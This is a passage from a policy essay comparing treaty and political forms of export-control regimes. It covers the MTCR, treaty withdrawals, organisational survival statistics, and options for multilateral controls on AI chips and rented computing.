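Some American commentators want to go further. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the September change "welcome, overdue, and wholly insufficient". Sean Wilson, a former White House space official, argues in CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* (2026) that the United States had misread its own commitment for decades by treating a presumption of denial as a policy of denial. On this view, recent presidents have corrected a mistake rather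 than weakened a rule.

Wilson is right that the text never banned most of these exports. But members of a political regime rely on their expectations of one another, and for decades other suppliers could expect the United States to refuse these exports. If that practice changes, the regime is weaker even though its text is the same.

The weakening is only partial. The 2025 memorandum reaffirmed the ban on exporting factories for Category I items. An August 2026 rule eased controls on many smaller drones, but the United States still applies MTCR controls to any drone able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide to the rule, *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*.

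Governments can reinterpret treaties as well. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broader reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which would have allowed tests of space-based defences that senators thought they had voted to ban. The Senate objected, and when it approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it added a condition that barred presidents from departing from the shared understanding of that treaty without the consent of the Senate or Congress. Presidents have had no such obstacle when reinterpreting the MTCR. In 2025 the State Department sent congressional committees a note twelve days before it announced the new drone policy. Legal form seems to protect a regime better from being weakened by reinterpretation than from ending completely, at least where the legislature defends its original understanding.

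### What it costs to leave a treaty

Governments have also left arms treaties, including some that they had helped to create.

| Treaty | Who left | Required notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | United States, 2019 | Six months | The treaty ended |
| Convention banning anti-personnel landmines | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which gave notice in 2025 | Six months | The treaty continues with about 160 parties |
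| NPT | North Korea, 2003 | Three months | The other parties have never agreed whether it legally left |

The United States accused Russia of deploying a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019. Russia denied the breach and kept the missile, so the treaty ended on 2 August. It had been in force for 31 years, 13 fewer than CoCom.

A notice period can give other governments time to bargain, but it can't make a country stay in a treaty. In March 1993 North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, the UN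 Security Council demanded that it retract the withdrawal, but it never did.

The landmine withdrawals were more orderly. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, recommended leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Parliaments then had to approve, and the governments had to notify the UN and wait six months. The Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December, about nine months after the recommendation. Until then the treaty still applied, so Estonia would have broken international law if it had laid anti-personnel mines in November.

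Ukraine could not leave in the same way because, under the convention, a withdrawing state that is fighting an armed conflict stays bound until the conflict ends. Instead, Ukraine told the UN in 2025 that it was suspending the convention's operation. Several parties objected that the convention doesn't allow this.

A government that leaves a treaty has to announce its decision, usually give reasons, and keep obeying the rules until its withdrawal takes effect. It also remains legally responsible for earlier breaches. A member of a supplier regime has none of these duties. It can send a letter, stop attending or, as the United States did with drones, remain a member and change its own policy. Its partners may respond by sharing less intelligence, but they could also do that to a state that leaves a treaty.

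These requirements delay a withdrawal, which helps if the government is wavering or its partners have something to offer. They do little to stop a government that has made up its mind. The five governments that withdrew from the landmine ban had accepted it for years, until Russia's invasion of Ukraine persuaded them that they might need the weapons.

### What the survival statistics can show

A few cases can't establish whether political arrangements generally last as long as treaties. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) gives the broadest evidence on formal intergovernmental organisations. Of those in its dataset, founded between 1815 and 2005, more than a third had died by 2015. A later version of the count gives 218 deaths among 561 organisations, or 39 per cent.

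Vabulas and Snidal found that 13 per cent of informal organisations had ended without a replacement, which looks much better than this, or than the 34 per cent they cite for formal ones. But informal organisations are younger on average, and age alone could produce the difference. If 1 per cent of surviving organisations ended each year, whatever their legal form, about 13 per cent of a group would have ended after 14 years and about 34 per cent after 41 years.

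A fairer comparison would use the hazard, the risk that an organisation still operating at a given age will cease to exist within the next year. Researchers could then compare formal and informal bodies of the same age with similar tasks. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni estimates hazards, but only for formal organisations, so the results can't show the effect of informality.

The same limit applies to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which uses hazard models and data on withdrawals from 1815 to 2014. It finds that several departures make an organisation more likely to die, but a single departure can leave its lifespan unchanged. When the dominant power in a region leaves, the remaining members sometimes reform and strengthen the organisation. If supplier regimes follow the same pattern, Wassenaar could survive the loss of a single large member. But a regime also depends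 on its members' share of the market, so losing one large supplier might matter more than losing several small ones.

Counting deaths also misses the other two kinds of failure. A researcher in 1985 might have recorded the dormant NSG as alive because its guidelines were still in use, and no such count would reflect the American drone policy. Dormancy seems to be common among formal bodies too. The political scientist Julia Gray found in 2018 that only about half of international economic organisations were functioning and the rest were dead or "zombies".

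Even a perfect comparison of failure rates would have a selection problem, because governments choose the legal form. They may sign treaties mostly where they already expect to comply, and treaties would then last longer even if legal form had no effect. Suppose that, whatever their legal form, 5 per cent of agreements that are easy to keep fail within 20 years, as do 30 per cent of hard ones. If governments put 80 of 100 easy agreements and 20 of 100 hard ones into treaties, and leave the rest political, 10 per cent of the treaties will fail within 20 years, compared with 25 per cent of the political arrangements.

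| | Easy | Hard | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties | 80 | 20 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10% |
| Political arrangements | 20 | 80 | 1 + 24 = 25 | 25% |

Treaties appear two and a half times as durable as political arrangements, although turning the political arrangements into treaties would not have saved any of them. The comparison could also be biased against treaties. If governments save treaties for problems where they fear cheating, treaties will be harder to sustain, and the comparison will understate how much the treaty form helps. To remove the bias, researchers would need something that pushed governments towards one form without affecting how much they wanted to cooperate. A change in domestic ratification rules might qualify.

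### Regimes among rivals

Ford argued in a 2022 article that the regimes against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons remain viable, while Wassenaar and the MTCR are poorly suited to today's rivalry between great powers. All five regimes have the same political form, so form can't explain the difference.

Ford reasons that great powers can be enemies and still not want anyone else to get nuclear weapons. A new nuclear state reduces the relative power of the existing ones and adds to the risk of accidents and escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT together during the Cold War for this reason, and both helped found the NSG. Ford thinks the United States and Russia also share some interest in stopping the spread of chemical and biological weapons, even though the United States accuses Russia of violating the treaties that ban them.

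Advanced conventional weapons and missiles are different, because rivals want to arm their own friends and deny technology to each other. Ford says governments built Wassenaar and the MTCR around the 1990s assumption that the major powers would cooperate against a few small "rogue" states. Russia now belongs to both and can use the consensus rule to block new controls or to stop other members from relaxing old ones. Wassenaar members' recent trouble agreeing on changes to the control lists, which the European Commission blames on Russia, fits this account. Ford would keep both regimes for cases like Iran and North Korea, but add smaller groups of like-minded suppliers.

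The history doesn't fit the MTCR perfectly. Its founders designed it before the Cold War ended, and its present difficulty comes from admitting Russia in 1995. Ford is also hardly neutral on whether the MTCR is out of date, because he ran the policy that loosened it.

The nuclear regimes are also less healthy than the word "viable" may suggest. Ford concedes that the NSG is stalemated over India's membership. Its members also can't agree to make supply conditional on the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. He lists China, Russia and South Korea among the suppliers that don't insist on it, and the United States and Japan among those that do. South Korea is an American ally, so commercial interests as well as rivalry divide the group.

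Still, shared interest explains more of the record than legal form does. The NPT has lost at most one party in more than half a century, while the INF Treaty, equally binding, ended once Washington no longer thought it worth keeping. But "shared interest" could explain any outcome if the only evidence for it is that a regime survived. Ford avoids this problem for nuclear weapons by pointing to what the existing nuclear powers lose when another country joins them, a reason that doesn't depend on the regimes' record. His case on chemical and biological weapons is weaker. The Australia Group's participants reaffirmed their commitment in June 2026, but neither Russia nor China is among them, so their agreement is little evidence of what rivals will do. The Zangger Committee is a better test because both countries belong to it. Its members still agreed on the heavy water amendment in November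 2025, nearly four years after Russia invaded Ukraine, though it was a minor change that relaxed a control.

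## What form suits controls on AI chips

AI chips are the processors that companies use by the thousand to train and run AI models. The United States restricts their sale to China, a rival great power, so they are the kind of technology that Ford expects Wassenaar to control badly. Wassenaar's members have not agreed on the most important controls on these chips. Instead, the United States writes its own rules, changes them fairly often, and presses its partners to match them.

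### How governments coordinate the controls now

Under the American foreign direct product rule, a product that a foreign company makes entirely outside the United States can need an American licence if the company used certain American technology or equipment. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. The United States can forbid the delivery, even though no American company is selling anything, because the factory almost certainly uses some American machines. Legal 500's *The Overuse of Unilateral Export Controls* points out that the rule covers much of the world's chipmaking, but also alienates allies and gives companies a reason to remove American parts from their supply chains.

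The United States needed partners to control the machines that make chips. In 2019 Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99 per cent of the market for the steppers and scanners that print circuit patterns on silicon. In October 2022 Washington stopped American companies from selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China, which risked giving Dutch and Japanese companies the rest of the equipment market too. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

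In late January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an agreement that some officials preferred to call an "understanding". They published no text, probably to make Chinese retaliation less likely. Sources told CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment and to stop their companies from selling substitutes for restricted American machines. Japan and the Netherlands each acted through national regulations, which took effect in July and September 2023 respectively. Neither regulation named China. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the Dutch used a national list because changing Wassenaar's list requires consensus and Russia would probably have vetoed the change. Some of the understanding may never become public, since Dutch officials can start refusing a type of licence without announcing it.

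In September 2024 the United States offered partners a more general incentive. It introduced new controls on items such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, but waived the licence requirement for countries that adopted equivalent controls. A government could therefore join the arrangement by changing its own law, without signing anything. Key allies are also exempt from some of the American rules that cover foreign-made equipment. In testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) proposed suspending those exemptions until the allies fully match American restrictions.

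In January 2025 the Biden administration tried a more ambitious approach, the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted almost every country into tiers. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on the computing power they could import, and China stayed barred. In effect, the United States was setting up a worldwide regime alone. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes objections to keeping some buyers at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 without ever enforcing it.

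The rescission is part of a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly concerns rented computing. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that since 2009 the United States had held that its export rules did not cover computing power provided over a network. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not legally buy. Now an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, in any country, will supply a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

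The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that someone there will divert them. American companies are exempt if they file reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export-control system.

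On 15 November 2026, the day before the rule came out, Singapore and nine other governments, including India, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed an American declaration on AI supply chains in San Francisco. It was the second declaration from Pax Silica, a State Department initiative that seven countries launched in December 2025 and that had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. The European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026. The original *Pax Silica Declaration* refers to shared commitments to prosperity and reliable supply chains, and is not legally binding. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the second declaration proposes five working groups, one of them on technology security, and mentions unauthorised technology transfers, but leaves open how governments will carry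 it out.

Pax Silica could become a forum for agreeing on export controls, but so far it has mostly dealt with minerals, factories and investment. The Netherlands was not among the ten San Francisco signatories, although a chip regime could hardly work without it.

Congress may soon add more rules. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put three bills into the annual defence bill, and the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval they needed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

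- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell processors for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment by foreign companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Partner governments would have 150 days to align their own controls.

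The Dutch government is resisting the MATCH Act, which would cover immersion lithography machines and support for ones already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, writes that the act looked unlikely to pass until chip smuggling through Singapore was revealed, and that the White House would still decide how strictly to apply it.

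### The A800 and H800

The first American chip thresholds show how quickly a control-list entry can go out of date. The October 2022 rule required a licence for a chip that reached two thresholds at once.

One threshold was a processing performance score of 4,800. Officials calculate the score by multiplying the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score of 4,992 (312 × 16) was over the threshold.

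The other threshold was for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because companies train large models on many chips at once. The A100 could transfer 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit. By early November 2022, about a month after the rule, Nvidia was offering the A800, which had the same processing performance but transferred only 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia later made the H800, a similar version of its more powerful H100.

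| Chip | Processing score | Transfer rate (GB per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |

On 17 October 2023 the United States dropped the transfer-rate test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also added a test of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to catch smaller chips that a buyer could combine. The new rule covers any data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. For example, a data-centre chip with a score of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7, so it needs a licence.

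The revision came 375 days after the original rule. In the meantime, Chinese companies could buy the H800 legally. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* notes that DeepSeek used H800s to train R1, the reasoning model that surprised investors in January 2025.

The United States could change these thresholds without any other government's consent, but doing so still took about as long as a full Wassenaar cycle. The delay came from the time officials needed to notice the problem, decide how much trade to give up, and find a measure that was harder to design around, not from treaties, consensus or parliaments. A better measure in 2022 would have helped more than a faster procedure, because the H800's processing score was more than three times the threshold from the start.

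### The case for Wassenaar

Wassenaar already has much of what a new group would have to build. Its experts know how to write technical entries, and its members, which include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, already incorporate its lists into their laws. A chip control adopted by all 42 members would also have more legitimacy than an American one, since Russia, India and South Africa would have agreed to it. Countries outside the group could copy it without seeming to take Washington's side.

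Russia can veto changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists, and it is unlikely to agree to controls aimed at China. Even without a veto, the yearly cycle for updating the lists is slow for chips. Wassenaar also leaves out Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and places with large data centres or a busy chip trade, such as Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

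The purpose of holding back China's AI industry also doesn't fit Wassenaar, whose founding document says that the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states. If members openly used it that way, they would give some support to critics who call the regimes a way for rich countries to keep their lead. At a September 2026 workshop run by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026), Australian officials and other participants discussed how the use of export controls against rivals has already affected the regimes' legitimacy.

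Some people therefore want a "Wassenaar minus one" that excludes Russia. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes the controls that individual members have adopted outside Wassenaar since 2024 as an early step towards a new regime, but adds that such a regime would need closer agreement on strategy. Wassenaar could still keep a shared minimum list of older technology that everyone wants to restrict, but it is poorly suited to setting the thresholds that matter most for AI.

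### The case for a small political group

The 2023 understanding shows that a few governments can coordinate controls quickly without a treaty. They agreed less than four months after the American controls came out, and both partners had new rules in force within another eight months. Wolf and Weinstein, in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime*, argue that the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave a core group of allies the chance to create a new regime. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* reports that semiconductor firms, as well as allies, want better coordination so that they can plan their investments.

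A group would add to the present understanding only if its members did more than meet. They could keep a common list of controlled goods, tell one another about refused licences, promise not to fill orders that another member has refused, and give notice before changing policy. The members would probably be the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany, where Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines.

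Taiwan is a strong reason for keeping such a group informal, because none of the other five governments recognises it as a state. A treaty would have to name Taiwan, which would raise the question of its status. In an informal group, Taiwanese officials can attend a technical meeting and change Taiwan's own export rules afterwards without anyone having to settle that question.

An informal group would also give the Netherlands and Japan some protection from Chinese retaliation. China's 2025 controls on rare earths, imposed in response to American trade actions, also hurt European companies, and Reiners thinks China might make an example of the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding with the United States. Secrecy offers limited protection, because China can read the Dutch regulations and see which machines stop arriving. But a government that describes a control as its own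 security decision gives China less reason to treat the control as part of an American campaign.

A political arrangement would be weak on durability and legitimacy. Washington would be free to loosen its controls the week after the others had tightened theirs. A few rich suppliers would also be deciding in private what everyone else may buy, which the Non-Aligned Movement already objects to. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers have called Pax Silica a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, even though Pax Silica has no control list.

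A new group also wouldn't make reluctant members act. The CSIS paper on allies' legal powers finds that allies can generally control advanced chips and equipment outside the regimes, though they often lack equivalents of the strongest American tools. Some allies' controls are weaker partly because their governments don't want stricter ones or can't enforce them.

### Brunel's treaty

Brunel (2024), in *Adopt a treaty for semiconductor export control*, proposes a binding "Wassenaar Treaty" among the United States, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. It would cover semiconductor technology and target countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Each member could veto another's proposed exports.

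Brunel, a technology lawyer, argues that the United States can't rely indefinitely on persuading exporting countries to turn down Chinese orders. A treaty would assure each member that its competitors faced the same limits. American companies should want this too, since controls that apply only to them send their customers to foreign rivals.

A better argument for a treaty, which Brunel doesn't make, is that it would bind the United States too. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a more capable chip than the H800 that Washington had blocked two years earlier. Under Brunel's rules, the Netherlands or Japan could have vetoed those sales. That assurance might matter a lot to the Dutch government, which has given up part of ASML's business in China, but the same veto is a good reason to doubt that an American president would sign.

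Much of what Brunel wants doesn't require a treaty. He attributes Wassenaar's voluntary nature to its lack of a veto, but CoCom's members could veto one another's exports without a treaty. A veto would also create a conflict of interest, because Japanese officials would have a say over ASML's orders while Japan's Nikon and Canon compete with ASML.

Brunel doesn't say how members would amend the list, and the treaty would be useless for chips if every change needed ratification. He acknowledges that getting two-thirds of the Senate would be difficult. With only six members, the number of ratifications needed is less of an obstacle than it was for Wassenaar's 33 founders. If each member independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all six would ratify is about 74 per cent.

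Taiwan and publicity are the harder problems for a treaty. Taiwan has joined binding agreements before, including the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", but China agreed to that arrangement and would not agree to this one. If the treaty named China as a target, the Dutch and German parliaments would also have to debate and approve a statement that their governments have avoided making.

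### A binding framework with an adjustable annex

The remaining option is a short treaty with the thresholds in an annex. Members could change the annex without ratifying the treaty again, as the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can change its schedules. The treaty would oblige members to control whatever was in the annex, to refuse orders that a partner had refused, and to give perhaps six months' notice before relaxing a control, and none of these promises would go out of date when Nvidia released a new chip.

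The main difficulty is deciding who can change the annex. If every member has a veto, the agreement is no better than a smaller Wassenaar. If a majority can outvote the Netherlands on lithography, the Dutch may not join. If the Dutch can opt out, China can buy lithography machines from them. One compromise would require consent only from members whose companies make the item, and let any member ask for a six-month control while the others study the proposal.

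Suppose a Japanese company had designed a machine just below the agreed threshold, as Nvidia did with the A800. Under this procedure, the United States or the Netherlands could ask for a temporary control within weeks, and Japan would then have six months to accept a permanent control or let the temporary one lapse. That would be much faster than the American revision of 2023, but Japan would have to accept in advance that other governments could halt its company's sales for six months.

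Companies would need to see the annex, but members could keep intelligence and licence refusals confidential. The treaty itself would be public, so it would have the same disadvantages as Brunel's treaty with regard to retaliation and Taiwan.

| | Wassenaar | Small political group | Brunel's treaty | Framework with annex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List speed | About a year, if nobody objects | Months, if the few main suppliers agree | Unclear; the proposal gives no amendment procedure | Weeks or months, after years of negotiation |
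| Secrecy | Private talks, public list | Strongest; governments can leave the understanding itself unpublished | Private talks, but a public commitment | Same as Brunel's treaty |
| Membership | 42, with Russia but not Taiwan | Any supplier, including Taiwan | Six, with a dispute over Taiwan's status | Similar to Brunel's treaty |
| Durability | The group lasts, but its list may fall behind | Weak if Washington changes policy | Better; leaving would normally take public notice | Better, and the list can change without weakening the duties |
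| Legitimacy | Highest, except with China | Low among countries outside it | Approved by parliaments, but openly aimed at China | Approved by parliaments; need not name a target |

A small political group looks like the best of the four forms for now, mainly because of Taiwan and the risk of retaliation. Speed is a weaker reason, because an annex could be nearly as fast. The framework would be better at holding the United States to its word, so the group's members might reasonably make their promises about notice and refused orders binding later, if they come to trust one another enough. Neither form would do much for countries outside the group.

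### Where the history applies

Like most of the older regimes, chip controls could start with a few suppliers, because three governments could restrict most of the equipment China needed for advanced chips. But with so few suppliers, each one is indispensable. The Netherlands is indispensable now, much as France was when the NSG began.

The history also suggests that China will not stay dependent on foreign suppliers. The new sellers that could undermine the controls are mostly Chinese companies, and the controls have given them a guaranteed market. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* finds that American restrictions have pushed Chinese chipmakers to replace American tools with domestic and third-country ones. An agreement among supplier countries can stop its members from taking the sales American companies lose, but it cannot stop China from building its own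 industry.

The older regimes offer no good precedent for controlling rented computing. They control goods, software and technology that go from one country to another, and customs officers can inspect the physical goods. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay there, and the company sends instructions and receives results over the internet.

The November 2026 rule sets a limit of 12 million units on the same processing scale as the chip thresholds. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them. A Malaysian data centre that rented 800 H100s to a Chinese company would be above the limit. The company might try to stay below it by renting from several centres, much as Nvidia stayed below the 2022 thresholds. Officials would find this hard to notice unless data centres in different countries reported their customers and someone compared the reports.

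An agreement among suppliers isn't enough to control computing power. The countries that host data centres matter too, although most of them make neither chips nor the machines for making them. The closest parallel is probably nuclear safeguards, which buyers accepted partly in return for peaceful nuclear technology. The American rule mostly threatens Malaysia and Singapore, while Pax Silica offers benefits, including help with buying American AI products. Pax Silica combines one declaration with separate bilateral agreements, a structure that ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes as flexible. Washington could use those agreements to trade access to chips for checks on data-centre customers.

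The biggest difference from CoCom is the behaviour of the leading supplier. The United States argued with its allies in CoCom for forty years, but they could nearly always expect it to want the stricter rule, which they can't expect on chips. In April 2025 Washington started requiring a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rule, and in July it said it would allow the sales. It allowed sales of the H200 that December. Now Congress is close to banning sales of Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer, while the president keeps some discretion over how to apply the controls on equipment.

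This record weakens the usual argument for flexibility. Changing a rule overnight may be convenient for an American official, but it is a problem for ASML, which plans its factories years ahead, and for the Dutch ministers who must defend the lost sales. It also makes them less willing to act first the next time Washington asks. Legislation could give partners some of the assurance of a treaty, since a president would need Congress to repeal it, but the proposed Blackwell ban would be guaranteed for only 18 months.

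The United States can still get cooperation by threatening to withhold its technology. If the MATCH Act passes, partners will have 150 days to adopt controls they had no vote on. This resembles one of four scenarios for 2029 that the French think tank Institut Montaigne put to a group of European experts, an "extraterritorial patchwork" in which Washington finds agreements too slow and relies on its own rules. This approach may well work for some years. But American technology will give Washington somewhat less leverage if foreign companies learn to do without it, as American aid did in CoCom once Europe recovered. Reiners also points out that European governments don't share Washington's interest in holding back China's AI industry, and that they benefit from Chinese competition with American AI companies.

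### An agreement that includes China

All four options are agreements to withhold technology from China, so China has no reason to join any of them. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the three bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). An agreement that included China would have to restrict the United States as well, or give China something it wants.

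The United States and China could strike a trade bargain. China is also a supplier, and its controls on rare earths showed that it can hurt chip users in return. Each country could promise the other a steady supply of some goods and keep its controls on the most dangerous ones. The two countries could also limit what they do with AI chips, for example by capping their largest computing clusters or agreeing not to sell advanced chips to certain third parties. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which included both Cold War rivals, is a partial precedent for an agreement about third parties.

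A cap on computing would be more like an arms control treaty than an export-control regime. Each government would need to know how many chips the other had and what it was using them for. The location tracking in the Chip Security Act might help count American chips, but China would hardly accept an American company's tracker in its data centres, and it would not cover Chinese-made chips. The two sides would need inspections or some technical method that both trusted.

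A binding public commitment with a notice period is more useful between rivals than among allies, because rivals meet less often, share less intelligence and have less goodwill to lose. Putin asked for a treaty in 2002 for roughly that reason. Verification would still matter more than whether the agreement was legally binding.

The two kinds of agreement could also conflict. If the United States promises the Netherlands that it will not sell China advanced chips, it can't offer those chips to Beijing in return for limits on computing. The conflict would be worst under Brunel's treaty, which would name China as a target and require the consent of five other governments to relax any control. An unpublished understanding that names no country would leave Washington freer to bargain with Beijing, but that freedom makes its partners nervous.
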